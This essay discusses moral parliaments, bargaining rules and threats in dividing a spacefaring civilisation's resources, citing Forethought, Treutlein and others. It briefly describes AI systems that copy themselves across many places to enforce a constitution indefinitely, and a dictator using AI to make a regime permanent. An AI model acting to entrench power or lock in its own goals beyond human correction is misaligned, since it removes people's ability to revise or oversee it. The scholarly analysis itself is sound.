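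Language models can also play the delegates and argue in words, so nobody has to assign numerical scores. ADEPT, a system described on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, stages debates among AI personas that represent ethical theories and groups with a stake in the decision. The blog warns that the "choice of personas drives everything". Without an indigenous health advocate, for example, some injustices may never come up. The blog recommends treating ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning, not an oracle. It also suggests peer review of the personas, since it is unclear who should judge whether they represent their views fairly.

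Other experiments have models debate as themselves, which shows how much discussion alone can change a verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models judged 1,000 everyday dilemmas from people who had asked online whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. Depending on the pair, they agreed at once in 53% to 66% of cases and still disagreed after four rounds in 9% to 17%. In the rest, at least one model changed its verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that discussed a decision in a group before rating its acceptability were more utilitarian than models that rated it alone.

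If the same tendency affected models acting as delegates, the parliament would favour one theory more than its share of seats warrants. A formula at least applies the same rule every time, so a critic can find a questionable step, such as multiplying the ratings, and test an alternative. A debate between models makes it harder to tell whether a theory lost because it had few delegates or because the model playing them argued badly.

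### How much the indeterminacy matters

One reply is that a person can try several rules and trust the result when the rules agree. A good compromise wins under most of them, as MiracleFeet does when the five worldviews have equal representation. Members of the Rethink Priorities team reached a similar view from using their tools, and said in an online question-and-answer session that animal welfare work held up well under many kinds of uncertainty, although the choice of aggregation method made a striking difference.

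Agreement between rules is better evidence when they use different information. In the example with three options, MFT, My Favourite Option and a majority vote all choose the first option for the same reason: it has more credence behind it. Counting them as three pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake of counting near-identical theories separately. The person also can't just give each rule seats in a second parliament, because that parliament would need a rule too.

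Another reply is that a parliament may be useful even if it only eliminates options. MiracleFeet beats contraception on all five worldviews, so no sensible rule would fund contraception alone. The main and neuron-based estimates both put fish last, and the bargainers give up funding them. These conclusions are more secure than any of the exact budget shares. But they mostly rule out options that are worse on every theory, which a person could reject without a parliament. In the three-option example, no option is worse than another on both theories, and the rules disagree on the hard question of whether to follow the more probable theory or accept a mediocre compromise.

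Supporters of a parliament can also point out that its rivals are not determinate either. MEC chooses the last of the three options instead of the first if a point on the second theory is worth more than about 1.22 points on the first. MFT makes the same switch if the first theory is split into two equal variants, since each variant would have only 27.5% credence. Newberry and Ord add that some theories treat many options as incomparable, and that on one understanding of MEC, even a tiny credence in such a theory makes every option incomparable with every other.

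This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MEC gives a definite answer as it stands. But MEC mainly lacks one kind of information, the exchange rates between theories, and a person who settles them can use them in every later decision. A parliament requires several unrelated choices, and someone has to set the agenda again each time. Those who believe in intertheoretic comparisons can also regard the exchange rates as facts to discover, whereas it is hard to see what fact could determine the approval threshold or whether delegates may agree on a lottery.

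Newberry and Ord largely concede the point. They observe that real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and that political theory has no accepted solution to borrow. They think that specifying a moral parliament completely may be about as hard as designing ideal government, though they regard this as a challenge and not a decisive objection. They also suggest that the parliament may work better as a practical method than as a definition of the right choice. Even if MEC is the correct standard, a person may get closer to the best decision by imagining what delegates would say than by trying to calculate expected choiceworthiness.

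That is plausible for a decision like Kira's dinner, where a person can see which dishes the delegates would strongly oppose. But someone who only imagines a debate still relies on a rule without stating it. Two people with the same credences could imagine the same delegates facing the three options, but one might picture them voting and the other picture them looking for something everyone could accept. The first person would choose the first option and the second person the middle one, and neither would have misunderstood the model.

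## How shares behave when the resources are cosmic

In the charity examples, switching rules moves part of a budget from one project to another. If the budget is all the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could reach, switching rules can move more than a quarter of it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that our local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and that each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives if computers can simulate human minds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach.

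If a person divided galaxies among her ethical theories, the split would depend heavily on how much could be put to use by each theory's standards. This matters less when she divides an ordinary budget.

### Limited and unlimited appetites

On some theories, value is proportional to resources. A total utilitarian thinks that twice as many galaxies, equally well used, could support twice as many happy lives and so be twice as good. Bostrom points out that non-utilitarians who value friendship, character or beauty may share this attitude, as long as they do not discount one person's good life because many others also have good lives.

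On other theories, a small part of the universe is nearly enough. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free, happy and peaceful people at any one time, on an Earth with its natural environment restored. Common sense suggests that no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If so, no future is more than 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, however many galaxies it fills. At Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star, common-sense utopia needs about ten stars.

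Suppose a person has 70% credence in a proportional theory and 30% in an easily satisfied one, which 1% of the resources would fully satisfy. Let y be the fraction of the resources given to the easily satisfied theory. The proportional theory scores 1 − y. The easily satisfied theory scores 100y until y reaches 1%, and 1 from then on.

If each theory owns a share and they do not trade, the proportional theory gets 70% of the accessible universe and scores 0.7. The easily satisfied theory gets 30% and scores 1, but it would also score 1 with only 1%. The other 29% achieves nothing on either theory.

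Asymmetric Nash bargaining from a zero point, where neither theory gets anything without a deal, maximises

(1 − y)^0.7 × (100y)^0.3

for values of y up to 1%. The product rises over that whole range. Beyond 1%, the second factor stays at 1 while the first keeps falling, so the solution is 99/1, with scores of 0.99 and 1.

The split stays at 99/1 as long as the person has at least 1% credence in each theory, so a proportional theory with only 1% credence would receive 99% of the universe's resources. The theory with 99% credence loses nothing under this split, even though giving so much to an improbable theory looks like fanaticism.

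If each theory starts out owning its share of the resources, Nash bargaining gives no unique answer. Without a deal, the easily satisfied theory already scores 1, the maximum, and the other theory scores 0.7. The easily satisfied theory therefore gains nothing from any possible agreement, so the Nash product is always zero and the formula ranks every split from 70/30 to 99/1 equally.

One could also require an agreement to include any improvement that makes no party worse off, which is one of Nash's conditions. This condition selects 99/1, as does the bargaining rule Lloyd proposed for the ownership model. But the marketplace drops the condition so that George can keep the money for his car, and by the same reasoning, leaving 29% of the universe idle seems acceptable.

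The result of bargaining from ownership is also sensitive to small changes in how a theory values resources. Suppose the easily satisfied theory gets 99% of its value from the first 1% of the resources and the other 1% from the rest. Its representative would then lose slightly by giving anything up and gain nothing in return, so the split stays at exactly 70/30, while bargaining from zero still gives 99/1.

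Many theories fall between these extremes. Suppose the 30% theory's value rises with the logarithm of the number of star systems, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If it bargains from zero with the proportional theory, it gets 13% of the resources when there are 100 star systems, but only 0.9% when there are 10²². With that 0.9%, it still achieves 91% of the value it could have had with all of them. Forethought finds the same tendency in a model of one person with a selfish part that values resources logarithmically and a moral part that values them proportionally. The moral part's share grows as the person gets richer. Under ownership, the logarithmic theory keeps 30% at any scale, because both representatives always want more.

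But even if a theory sets a limit on value, its representative may not settle for a small share of resources. Forethought notes that a theory may count happy lives everywhere, including those of alien civilisations. If there are already very many, anything we add is a small change to a large total, and over such a small change, value rises almost in proportion to resources, even if it levels off eventually. Suppose value rises with the square root of all well-used resources. If ours are the only ones, using half of them achieves 71% of the value of using them all. If other civilisations already use 1,000 times as much, using half of ours adds almost exactly half the value that using all of ours would. The theory's representative would then bargain much like the representative of a theory on which value is proportional to resources, although each extra galaxy still adds less value than the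 last.

### When both theories want everything

If both theories are proportional and each assigns no value to the other's use of resources, their scores are x and 1 − x, where x is the first theory's share. With credences of 70% and 30%, ownership gives a 70/30 split. Nash bargaining from zero gives the same split, because it divides a fixed total in proportion to credence. Bargaining from ownership leaves the split unchanged, since any gain for one theory is an equal loss for the other.

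So the choice of disagreement point makes no difference here, whereas in the earlier case it shifted 29% of the universe. But the result is less attractive. The 30% theory scored 1 when it was easily satisfied and now scores 0.3, while the 70% theory scores 0.7 instead of the 0.99 it could get in the earlier case by bargaining from zero. The theories can do better only if they value different resources or find a use that both think is good.

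### What the theories could trade

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the gains from such trade could be enormous. They write about groups of people with different moral views, but much of their reasoning also applies to theories in one person's head. In their main example, most of society wants a common-sense utopia and a smaller group is totally utilitarian. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, so each group gets a future that is almost as good as possible by its own standards.

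The Milky Way has between 10¹¹ and 10¹² stars, so it contains at most about one ten-billionth of the accessible star systems. Suppose the proportional theory owns 70% of every galaxy and the other theory, which cares only about the Milky Way and values it in proportion to the share it controls, owns 30%. If the first theory trades its share of the Milky Way for the second's share of everything else, the first theory's score rises from 0.7 to almost exactly 1, and the second's from 0.3 to 1. Both theories gain, so bargaining from ownership has a clear answer here.

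Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a division of this kind without any bargaining. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They report that Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014, to preserve the Milky Way and turn nearly everything else into matter arranged for pleasure. They consider the case for their division strong but not definitive. A strict maximiser could object that preserving even one galaxy is a loss, since by Bostrom's figures the Milky Way could hold up to 10²² people. The bargaining models measure this loss only as a fraction of the available resources, which makes it negligible even though the number of lives is not.

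Theories can also differ about time, risk and kinds of resources. Some give more weight to benefits that come soon. Some value rocky planets suitable for life, or beautiful regions of space, while for others energy is enough. Distant galaxies may already be inhabited, so under a cautious theory it might be worth exchanging a large but uncertain claim for a small, safe one nearby. Forethought expects people who value each additional resource less to trade away most of what they own for this reason.

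Even a slight concern about risk can settle the case that had no unique answer. Suppose the easily satisfied theory's 30% share has a 1% chance of proving useless, and the proportional theory's representative can offer it a safe 1% of the universe instead. Accepting raises the easily satisfied theory's expected score from 0.99 to 1. The Nash product is then no longer always zero, and the solution gives 99% to the proportional theory and 1% to the easily satisfied one. A slight preference for more resources would have kept the split at 70/30.

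Even on an easily satisfied theory, what happens in the rest of the universe may matter. Forethought observes that making a wonderful society ten times larger does not seem to make it ten times better, but making a hellish one ten times larger plausibly makes it ten times worse. On a theory that reflects both intuitions, a small part of the universe is enough for the good, but suffering matters wherever it occurs. The theory's representative could offer its spare 29% in return for a promise to create no suffering in the other 99%. Without that promise, a 99/1 split could be a disaster on that theory.

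Other views leave less room for a deal. Baum and Owe discuss the position that people should leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is, because natural processes have value of their own. They doubt it, but suppose someone has 30% credence in it. On this view, every galaxy developed under the other theory is a loss, however many are left untouched, so the galaxies are again split 70/30.

### Hybrid and shared uses

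Two proportional theories can still gain if some use of resources is good according to both. Forethought gives the example of one view that values only bliss and another that mainly values wisdom. A compromise might be to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If this scores 0.9 on each theory, using all the resources this way raises their scores from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 each.

Such gains are limited. When two parties start with half the resources each, a perfect hybrid can at most double what each has. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources to be nearly ideal on a hundred different value systems. The gains can be larger when many parties jointly fund something they all care about a little, as in the earlier example of a million people who give up their private projects.

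But they may not choose the good with the widest appeal. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to their nation at a hundredth of the value of a private project, and a good that everyone shares at a ten-thousandth. Of ten billion people, one billion share the nationalist's loyalty. Joining that billion multiplies the value of the nationalist's contribution by 10⁹ × 0.01, or ten million, while joining all ten billion multiplies it by 10¹⁰ × 0.0001, or one million. Representatives of similar theories could likewise agree on a use that has little value according to the other theories.

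Similar moral views do not guarantee a good hybrid either. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for the same general purpose and no act of worship satisfies them both.

### If only a few uses are any good

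The main worry about proportional shares is that almost all the value may lie in a few very specific uses of resources. Forethought calls this hypothesis "extremity of the best". More precisely, the hypothesis is that likely future uses that are beneficial but not among the very best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best. The restriction to likely uses is important because nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but people will not choose arrangements at random.

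If the hypothesis is true on some theory and that theory controls a fraction s of the universe, its score is between s and s + 0.001(1 − s). A 30% share secures about 30% of the possible value, because the other 70% of the universe adds almost nothing. If the theory has no share, its score is below 0.1%, even if the other theories' shares are used to create flourishing civilisations everywhere.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Forethought begins with hedonism, on which only the quality of experience matters. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said much the same of the moments before his epileptic seizures. In a preliminary survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight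 rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may follow a similar rule. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. That suggests they do not think the best possible experience is 1,000 times better than their own best.

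We can infer little from this about minds very different from ours. People did not evolve to be happy, and evolution may have made agony easier to produce than joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a moment but cannot gain nearly as much in one. Other beings might be capable of far greater joy. The question is even harder for theories on which knowledge or beauty matters, and Forethought remains agnostic.

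The worry is more serious if a theory's supporters disagree about details. Two people might both accept classical utilitarianism but disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. On Forethought's account, they would then disagree about what a nearly ideal future looks like. Suppose a person's 30% credence in hedonism is made up of 1% in each of 30 versions, and the best use of resources under each version is almost worthless under the others. Hedonism as a whole gets 30% of the universe, but each version scores only about 0.01.

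As with other shared projects, agreeing on a single use would be better than dividing the resources if, on each version, that use were worth more than a thirtieth as much as the favourite. This is normally easy to achieve. But if extremity of the best is true on every version, a compromise that is not close to ideal will probably be worth less than a thousandth as much as the favourite. Extremity of the best therefore makes having only a small share a large loss, and also removes the most obvious way of improving on it.

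Among real people, the right theory may have hardly any share at the start. Forethought doubts that people will agree on what is best, even with much more time and help to reflect. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem alien and fail to motivate people. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same values. Few people today have an unlimited appetite for resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think altruists are unusually likely to have one. They roughly guess that if one in 1,000 people is an altruist, about one in 100 people with such an appetite will be. But some of the others would want galaxies for selfish or ideological reasons, and the altruists might not agree with one another.

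Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade is the most likely way to reach a future with most of the possible value, if such futures are hard to reach. Leaving threats aside, they expect it to work on most views where extra resources eventually add little value, and to fail mainly on views where value grows in proportion to resources. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These figures are judgements, not the output of a model, but they show that even fairly optimistic writers are far from expecting trade to satisfy everyone.

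One advantage of basing a parliament on a single person's credences is that a theory can get a share even if no one else believes it. But that person can only give shares to theories she has thought of, and if the best uses of the universe are as strange as Forethought suspects, the right theory may not be among them.

### What the single-sum rules would do

MEC and variance voting, which do not start from shares, give results that depend on how the person scales the theories. Suppose the best outcome on the proportional theory is worth k times as much as the best outcome on the easily satisfied one. Under MEC, giving 1% of the universe to the easily satisfied theory adds 0.3 to the expected total and subtracts 0.7 × 0.01k, so it is worth doing only if k is below about 43.

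If the best outcomes count equally, k is 1 and the split is 99/1. If the first star system instead has the same value on both theories, k is 100 and the proportional theory gets everything, because value on that theory keeps rising with more star systems after it has stopped rising on the other. Forethought considers several ways of setting the scale, such as equalising the range or the variance, or treating a stubbed toe as equally bad on each theory. None of them makes the best outcome better on a view with a reasonable upper limit than on one without a limit. The scale therefore tends to favour the proportional theory or neither.

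For variance voting, suppose the options are all possible ways of dividing the universe, weighted equally. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.289 on the proportional theory but only 0.058 on the easily satisfied one, which gives the maximum score to 99% of the divisions. Rescaling to equalize the variances therefore magnifies the difference between satisfying the easily satisfied theory and ignoring it, so that theory gets the 1% it needs whenever its credence is above about 0.2%.

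The table gives the split for three cases, with the more probable theory's share first. In all three, the more probable theory is proportional.

| Rule | Other theory easily satisfied, 30% credence | Other theory proportional, 30% credence | Other theory easily satisfied, 0.5% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership without trade | 70/30 | 70/30 | 99.5/0.5 |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 99/1 | 70/30 | 99.5/0.5 |
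| Nash bargaining from ownership | Anything from 70/30 to 99/1 | 70/30 | 99.5/0.5 |
| Variance voting | 99/1 | 100/0 | 99/1 |
| MEC, best outcomes equal | 99/1 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| MEC, first star system equal | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

An unlikely theory that is easy to satisfy does well under several rules, and best under variance voting. An unlikely theory that values resources in proportion to their amount needs a rule that divides resources into shares or lets theories bargain. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would give such a theory the whole universe only if its stakes were large enough to outweigh its low credence, and the other theory would then get nothing.

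This protection can reduce the average value achieved. If exactly one of two proportional theories is true, and the person's credences are reasonable, a 70/30 split achieves on average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the value possible on the true theory. Giving everything to the more probable theory would achieve 70% on average, but with a 30% chance of achieving nothing. With 100 equally probable theories, both approaches achieve 1% on average, but equal shares guarantee that 1%, while following a single theory gives a 1% chance of everything. Someone who thinks moral uncertainty is like any other gamble has no reason to prefer the guarantee, but someone looking for a compromise between theories does, although a guarantee of only 1% is a weak compromise.

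Concentrated value strengthens the case for shares in one respect, because it makes the single-sum rules more prone to fanaticism. Under variance voting, a theory with 1% credence can determine how everything is used if it assigns value to only one in a million uses of the universe. A theory that forbids only one option in a million can decide the outcome for the same reason.

Forethought describes a similar escalation under MEC. A view on which the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones can outweigh a more probable view on which they are only ten times better. A view on which they are 100,000 times better can outweigh that one, and a view on which they are ten billion times better can outweigh them all, unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise. If each theory instead gets a share of resources equal to its credence, a theory with 1% credence gets 1% of the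 universe, or about 10²⁰ star systems, however extreme its claims are.

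## Decisions about the future that cannot be divided

Some choices about the long-term future must be the same for everyone. Giving a theory control of 1% of the universe achieves little by that theory's standards if it condemns what happens in the other 99%. A temporary halt to space settlement works only if nobody leaves. A law against creating minds that suffer largely fails if it covers only a third of the galaxies and suffering is equally bad in the rest.

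Whether to set up a world government is another example. Forethought imagines that advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The expected value of the future is therefore higher without the government (99% of what it could be) than with it (95%). A theory that puts survival above everything else would still favor setting it up. People with 30% credence in that theory cannot give it a proportional share of the decision, because they cannot set up 30% of a world government.

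### Banning what others do with their share

Suppose a person has 70% credence in an expansionist theory and 30% in a protective one. On the expansionist theory, people should fill the universe with thriving civilisations. The most efficient way to run these uses digital workers that suffer, while humane methods achieve 90% as much. Each percent of the universe therefore scores 1 point if run with suffering workers and 0.9 if run humanely. On the protective theory, each percent under protective control scores 1 point, and each percent run with suffering workers subtracts 2 points, whoever owns it.

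If each representative controls their theory's share of the universe and they make no deal, the expansionist score is 70 and the protective score is 30 − 140 = −110. But the protective representative can offer some of its galaxies in return for a ban everywhere. The ban would lower the expansionist score by 7 points, and an extra 7.8% of the universe would make up for that. Both sides are better off if the protective representative transfers more than 7.8% of the universe, up to its full 30%.

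Under the Nash formula, the protective representative gives up its full 30% of the universe. The expansionist side then runs the whole universe humanely and scores 90, while the protective side scores 0. Because the protective side gains so much from the ban, giving up one more percent of the universe reduces its gain by only about 1% but raises the expansionist side's gain by more than 4%.

In a parliament that votes on the ban alone, 70 delegates defeat it. If the delegates decide about the ban and the galaxies together, the imagined lottery is worth 70 to one side and −110 to the other, the same as separate ownership. Both sides then have reason to agree to a deal that includes the ban and gives the expansionists control of at least 78% of the universe.

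If the person has only 5% credence in the protective theory, its representative can negotiate only a partial ban, because handing over 5% of the universe does not make up for the losses from a complete one.

| Method | Where the ban applies, at 30% credence | At 5% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the ban alone | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Ownership without contracts | The protective share | The protective share |
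| Ownership with a Nash contract | Everywhere | About 29% of the universe |
| Nash bargaining from the worst case, weighted by credence | Everywhere | Half the universe |

A partial ban has no value under a theory in which a single violation is as bad as a universe full of them. That theory's representative could at best secure a chance of a complete ban.

Voting has the opposite fault if the credences are reversed. With 70% of the delegates, the protective side can impose the ban without giving up anything in return, and it could just as easily ban something harmless.

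### Threats

The expansionists in this example want cheap labour, not suffering, but they end up with the whole universe because the other side will give up so much to stop them. Someone could exploit the same effect on purpose. Forethought describes Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for uses he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

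*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, by Johannes Treutlein, gives an example in which two parties can agree on an outcome that scores 4 for each, one that scores 2 for the first and 5 for the second, one that scores 5 for the first and 2 for the second, or a lottery among these. If each pursues only its own aims, both score 3. The second party can also act to lower its own score to 2 and the first party's to −3. With equal credences, the Nash solution depends on what counts as failing to agree.

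| Disagreement point | Scores there | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own aims | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Random dictator | 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |
| Worst case over undominated outcomes | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| The second party carries out its threat | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |
| Worst case over all outcomes | −4, 2 | 2, 5 |

(The paper gives the fourth solution as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the threat.) The threat leaves the first party with less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. The last row is even worse for the first party, although nobody has threatened anything. If the worst case is chosen from every possible outcome, a party benefits just from being able to do harm.

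The first three disagreement points do not reward the threat, because they exclude acts that are bad for both sides. But they would not exclude the suffering workers, because cheap labour is good on the expansionist theory. As Treutlein notes, the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which default one assumes. The expansionists are extorting payment if the default is a universe without suffering minds, but selling a right they own if the default is separate ownership.

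*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three conditions that extortion must meet to work well, and Treutlein's example meets all of them. The threatener has a lot to gain compared with what it could lose, here 1.75 points against 1. The target has little to gain by refusing compared with what it could lose, here 0.5 points against 5.5. And the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener, by 6 points against 1.

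Bostrom wanted to forbid delegates in an imagined parliament from making threats, but such a rule has to define what counts as a threat. Another approach is to design the bargaining rule so that parties gain nothing by making threats. Treutlein suggests investigating one such proposal, the ROSE value. It requires that the outcome stay the same if every party gets a button that destroys some of another party's score without lowering the score of whoever presses it. A party can still demand compensation for giving up something it benefits from, but the amount depends on its own benefit and not on the harm it could do. On that principle, the compensation for banning suffering workers should be closer to 8% of the universe than 30%. The proposal does not fully deal with conditional threats, which are hard to distinguish from conditional offers of help.

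Macé (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarises DiGiovanni and colleagues' finding that agents who are transparent enough to one another each have an incentive to avoid catastrophic failures in negotiation. Delegates in one person's head could be completely transparent to one another, though rival groups in a future civilisation might not be. Even between transparent agents, this incentive does not stop a threatener from getting the better deal.

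Real groups cannot simply assume that nobody will make threats, and Forethought thinks threats could undo much of the benefit of moral trade over the future. If one unit of suffering outweighs 100 units of happiness, threats carried out with 1% of the universe's resources would more than cancel the good done with the other 99%. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought is unsure whether all the groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last. There is little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

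### Agreements at a distance

Trades and bans also have to last after the parties separate. Forethought thinks a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, because targets are hard to hit from light years away and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. A group that had promised not to create suffering minds might therefore break its promise safely once it had settled.

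One solution is to set up enforcement before anyone leaves. Forethought describes AI systems that could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of themselves in many places and reloading the originals to check that their goals had not changed. Contracts would then be reliable, but bad ones would also be permanent.

Treutlein's model covers a more extreme case, in which the parties can neither communicate nor enforce anything. A vast universe may contain distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. If one person's decision to compromise is evidence that these agents will compromise too, the person and the agents may all do better by serving a mixture of everyone's values. This is called evidential cooperation.

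Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. Let p(s|t) be the probability that an agent of type t gives to another agent's being of type s, and let u(s,t) be what an agent of type s contributes to the score of type t. If there are n agents and n is large, the expected score of type t is approximately

(n − 1) × [the sum of p(s|t) × u(s,t) over all types s].

What an agent does for itself in its own part of the universe hardly matters, because there are so many others. A compromise benefits agents with one set of values if they expect to gain more from agents with other values than they expect to lose through the concessions of agents like themselves. The more an agent expects others to share its values, the less it can gain from a compromise.

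Treutlein calculates how quickly the gains shrink when there are two types and the parties adopt the Nash solution. The table gives the increase in each type's expected score compared with no cooperation. In the last column, each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another agent shares one's values | Value rises with the square root of resources | Value rises with the logarithm |
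|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square roots, halving a small probability that others have different values cuts the gain to about a quarter, because each agent expects less help from the other type and has less reason to help it. With logarithms, the gain shrinks more slowly because a small amount of help is worth so much to whoever receives it.

The parties must also choose the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that if they maximise different weighted sums of everyone's scores, they generally miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. The paper favours the Nash solution, with each type's prior probability as its exponent, partly because it is simple enough for distant agents to think of independently. That is a judgement about what such agents would find natural, and the mathematics does not guarantee it.

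With three or more parties, some may do better by leaving the others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, three parties score 3 each if they act alone. The first two can do a lot for the third, but it can do little for them. The Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, although the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. In another example, cooperation between two parties harms the third so much that under every agreement, either someone is worse off than if they all acted alone, or some parties could do better by leaving another out.

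Treutlein therefore suggests a different disagreement point. Each party gets the most it could secure if the others formed the alliances that were worst for it, provided those alliances still served their own members efficiently. Acts that only hurt others do not count, so this point also does not reward pure threats. With this disagreement point, a stable agreement always exists if the parties' contributions are additive. The same issue arises in the ownership model, where two theories' representatives can sign a contract that leaves out a third.

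### Now or after reflection

A person could hold her parliament now, using today's credences, or after a long period of reflection. The main reason to wait is that she may learn which theory is right. Suppose a choice she cannot divide depends on which of two theories is true, and she has 60% credence in one of them. If she follows that theory now, she has a 60% chance of being right. If reflection would leave her 90% sure of one theory or the other, waiting would raise her chance to 90%.

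But someone else may take control while she waits. If there is a probability r that this happens and the result is worthless, waiting is better only if

0.9(1 − r) > 0.6,

so r must be below one in three. If reflection would leave her only 70% sure, r must be below one in seven. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much she can expect to learn as well as on how safe it is to wait.

Mistakes in an early division could also be permanent. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first allocation might last as long as civilisation does. If a theory had 5% of the credence at the time of settlement, only 5% of the galaxies might be devoted to it even after people had found decisive arguments for it. The owners of the other galaxies could change their minds and use them differently, unless they had bound themselves to their original plans. Forethought suggests postponing irreversible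 decisions and encouraging moral reflection before anyone makes them.

The argument for acting early is that power may become more concentrated. Forethought describes a dictator who first secures power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then develops AI that makes the regime permanent. A parliament that met after that would have nothing left to allocate. An early agreement, made while the supporters of several theories still had some bargaining power, could at least guarantee those theories a share.

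Delay can also make people harder to satisfy. Forethought considers people who care most about personal comforts, which they soon have enough of, but who would always like somewhat more of everything else. If they bargained now, the comforts alone might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they have the comforts with or without an agreement, so they would bargain only over the other things, which they always want more of. The same formula could then give them a much larger part of the universe.

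These considerations favour an early agreement that prevents anyone from taking everything but leaves most of the allocation undecided. Forethought's suggestions include spreading power among several countries and companies, temporarily banning space settlement, and requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. A personal parliament would need similar rules, and Newberry and Ord leave open when it should repeal its policies.

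A temporary ban on settlement is easier to reverse than a premature division, because people can settle an empty galaxy later but may be unable to remove settlers who can defend themselves. The ban has to cover everyone, though, and an authority powerful enough to stop every launch might also be able to keep it in place after it was due to expire.
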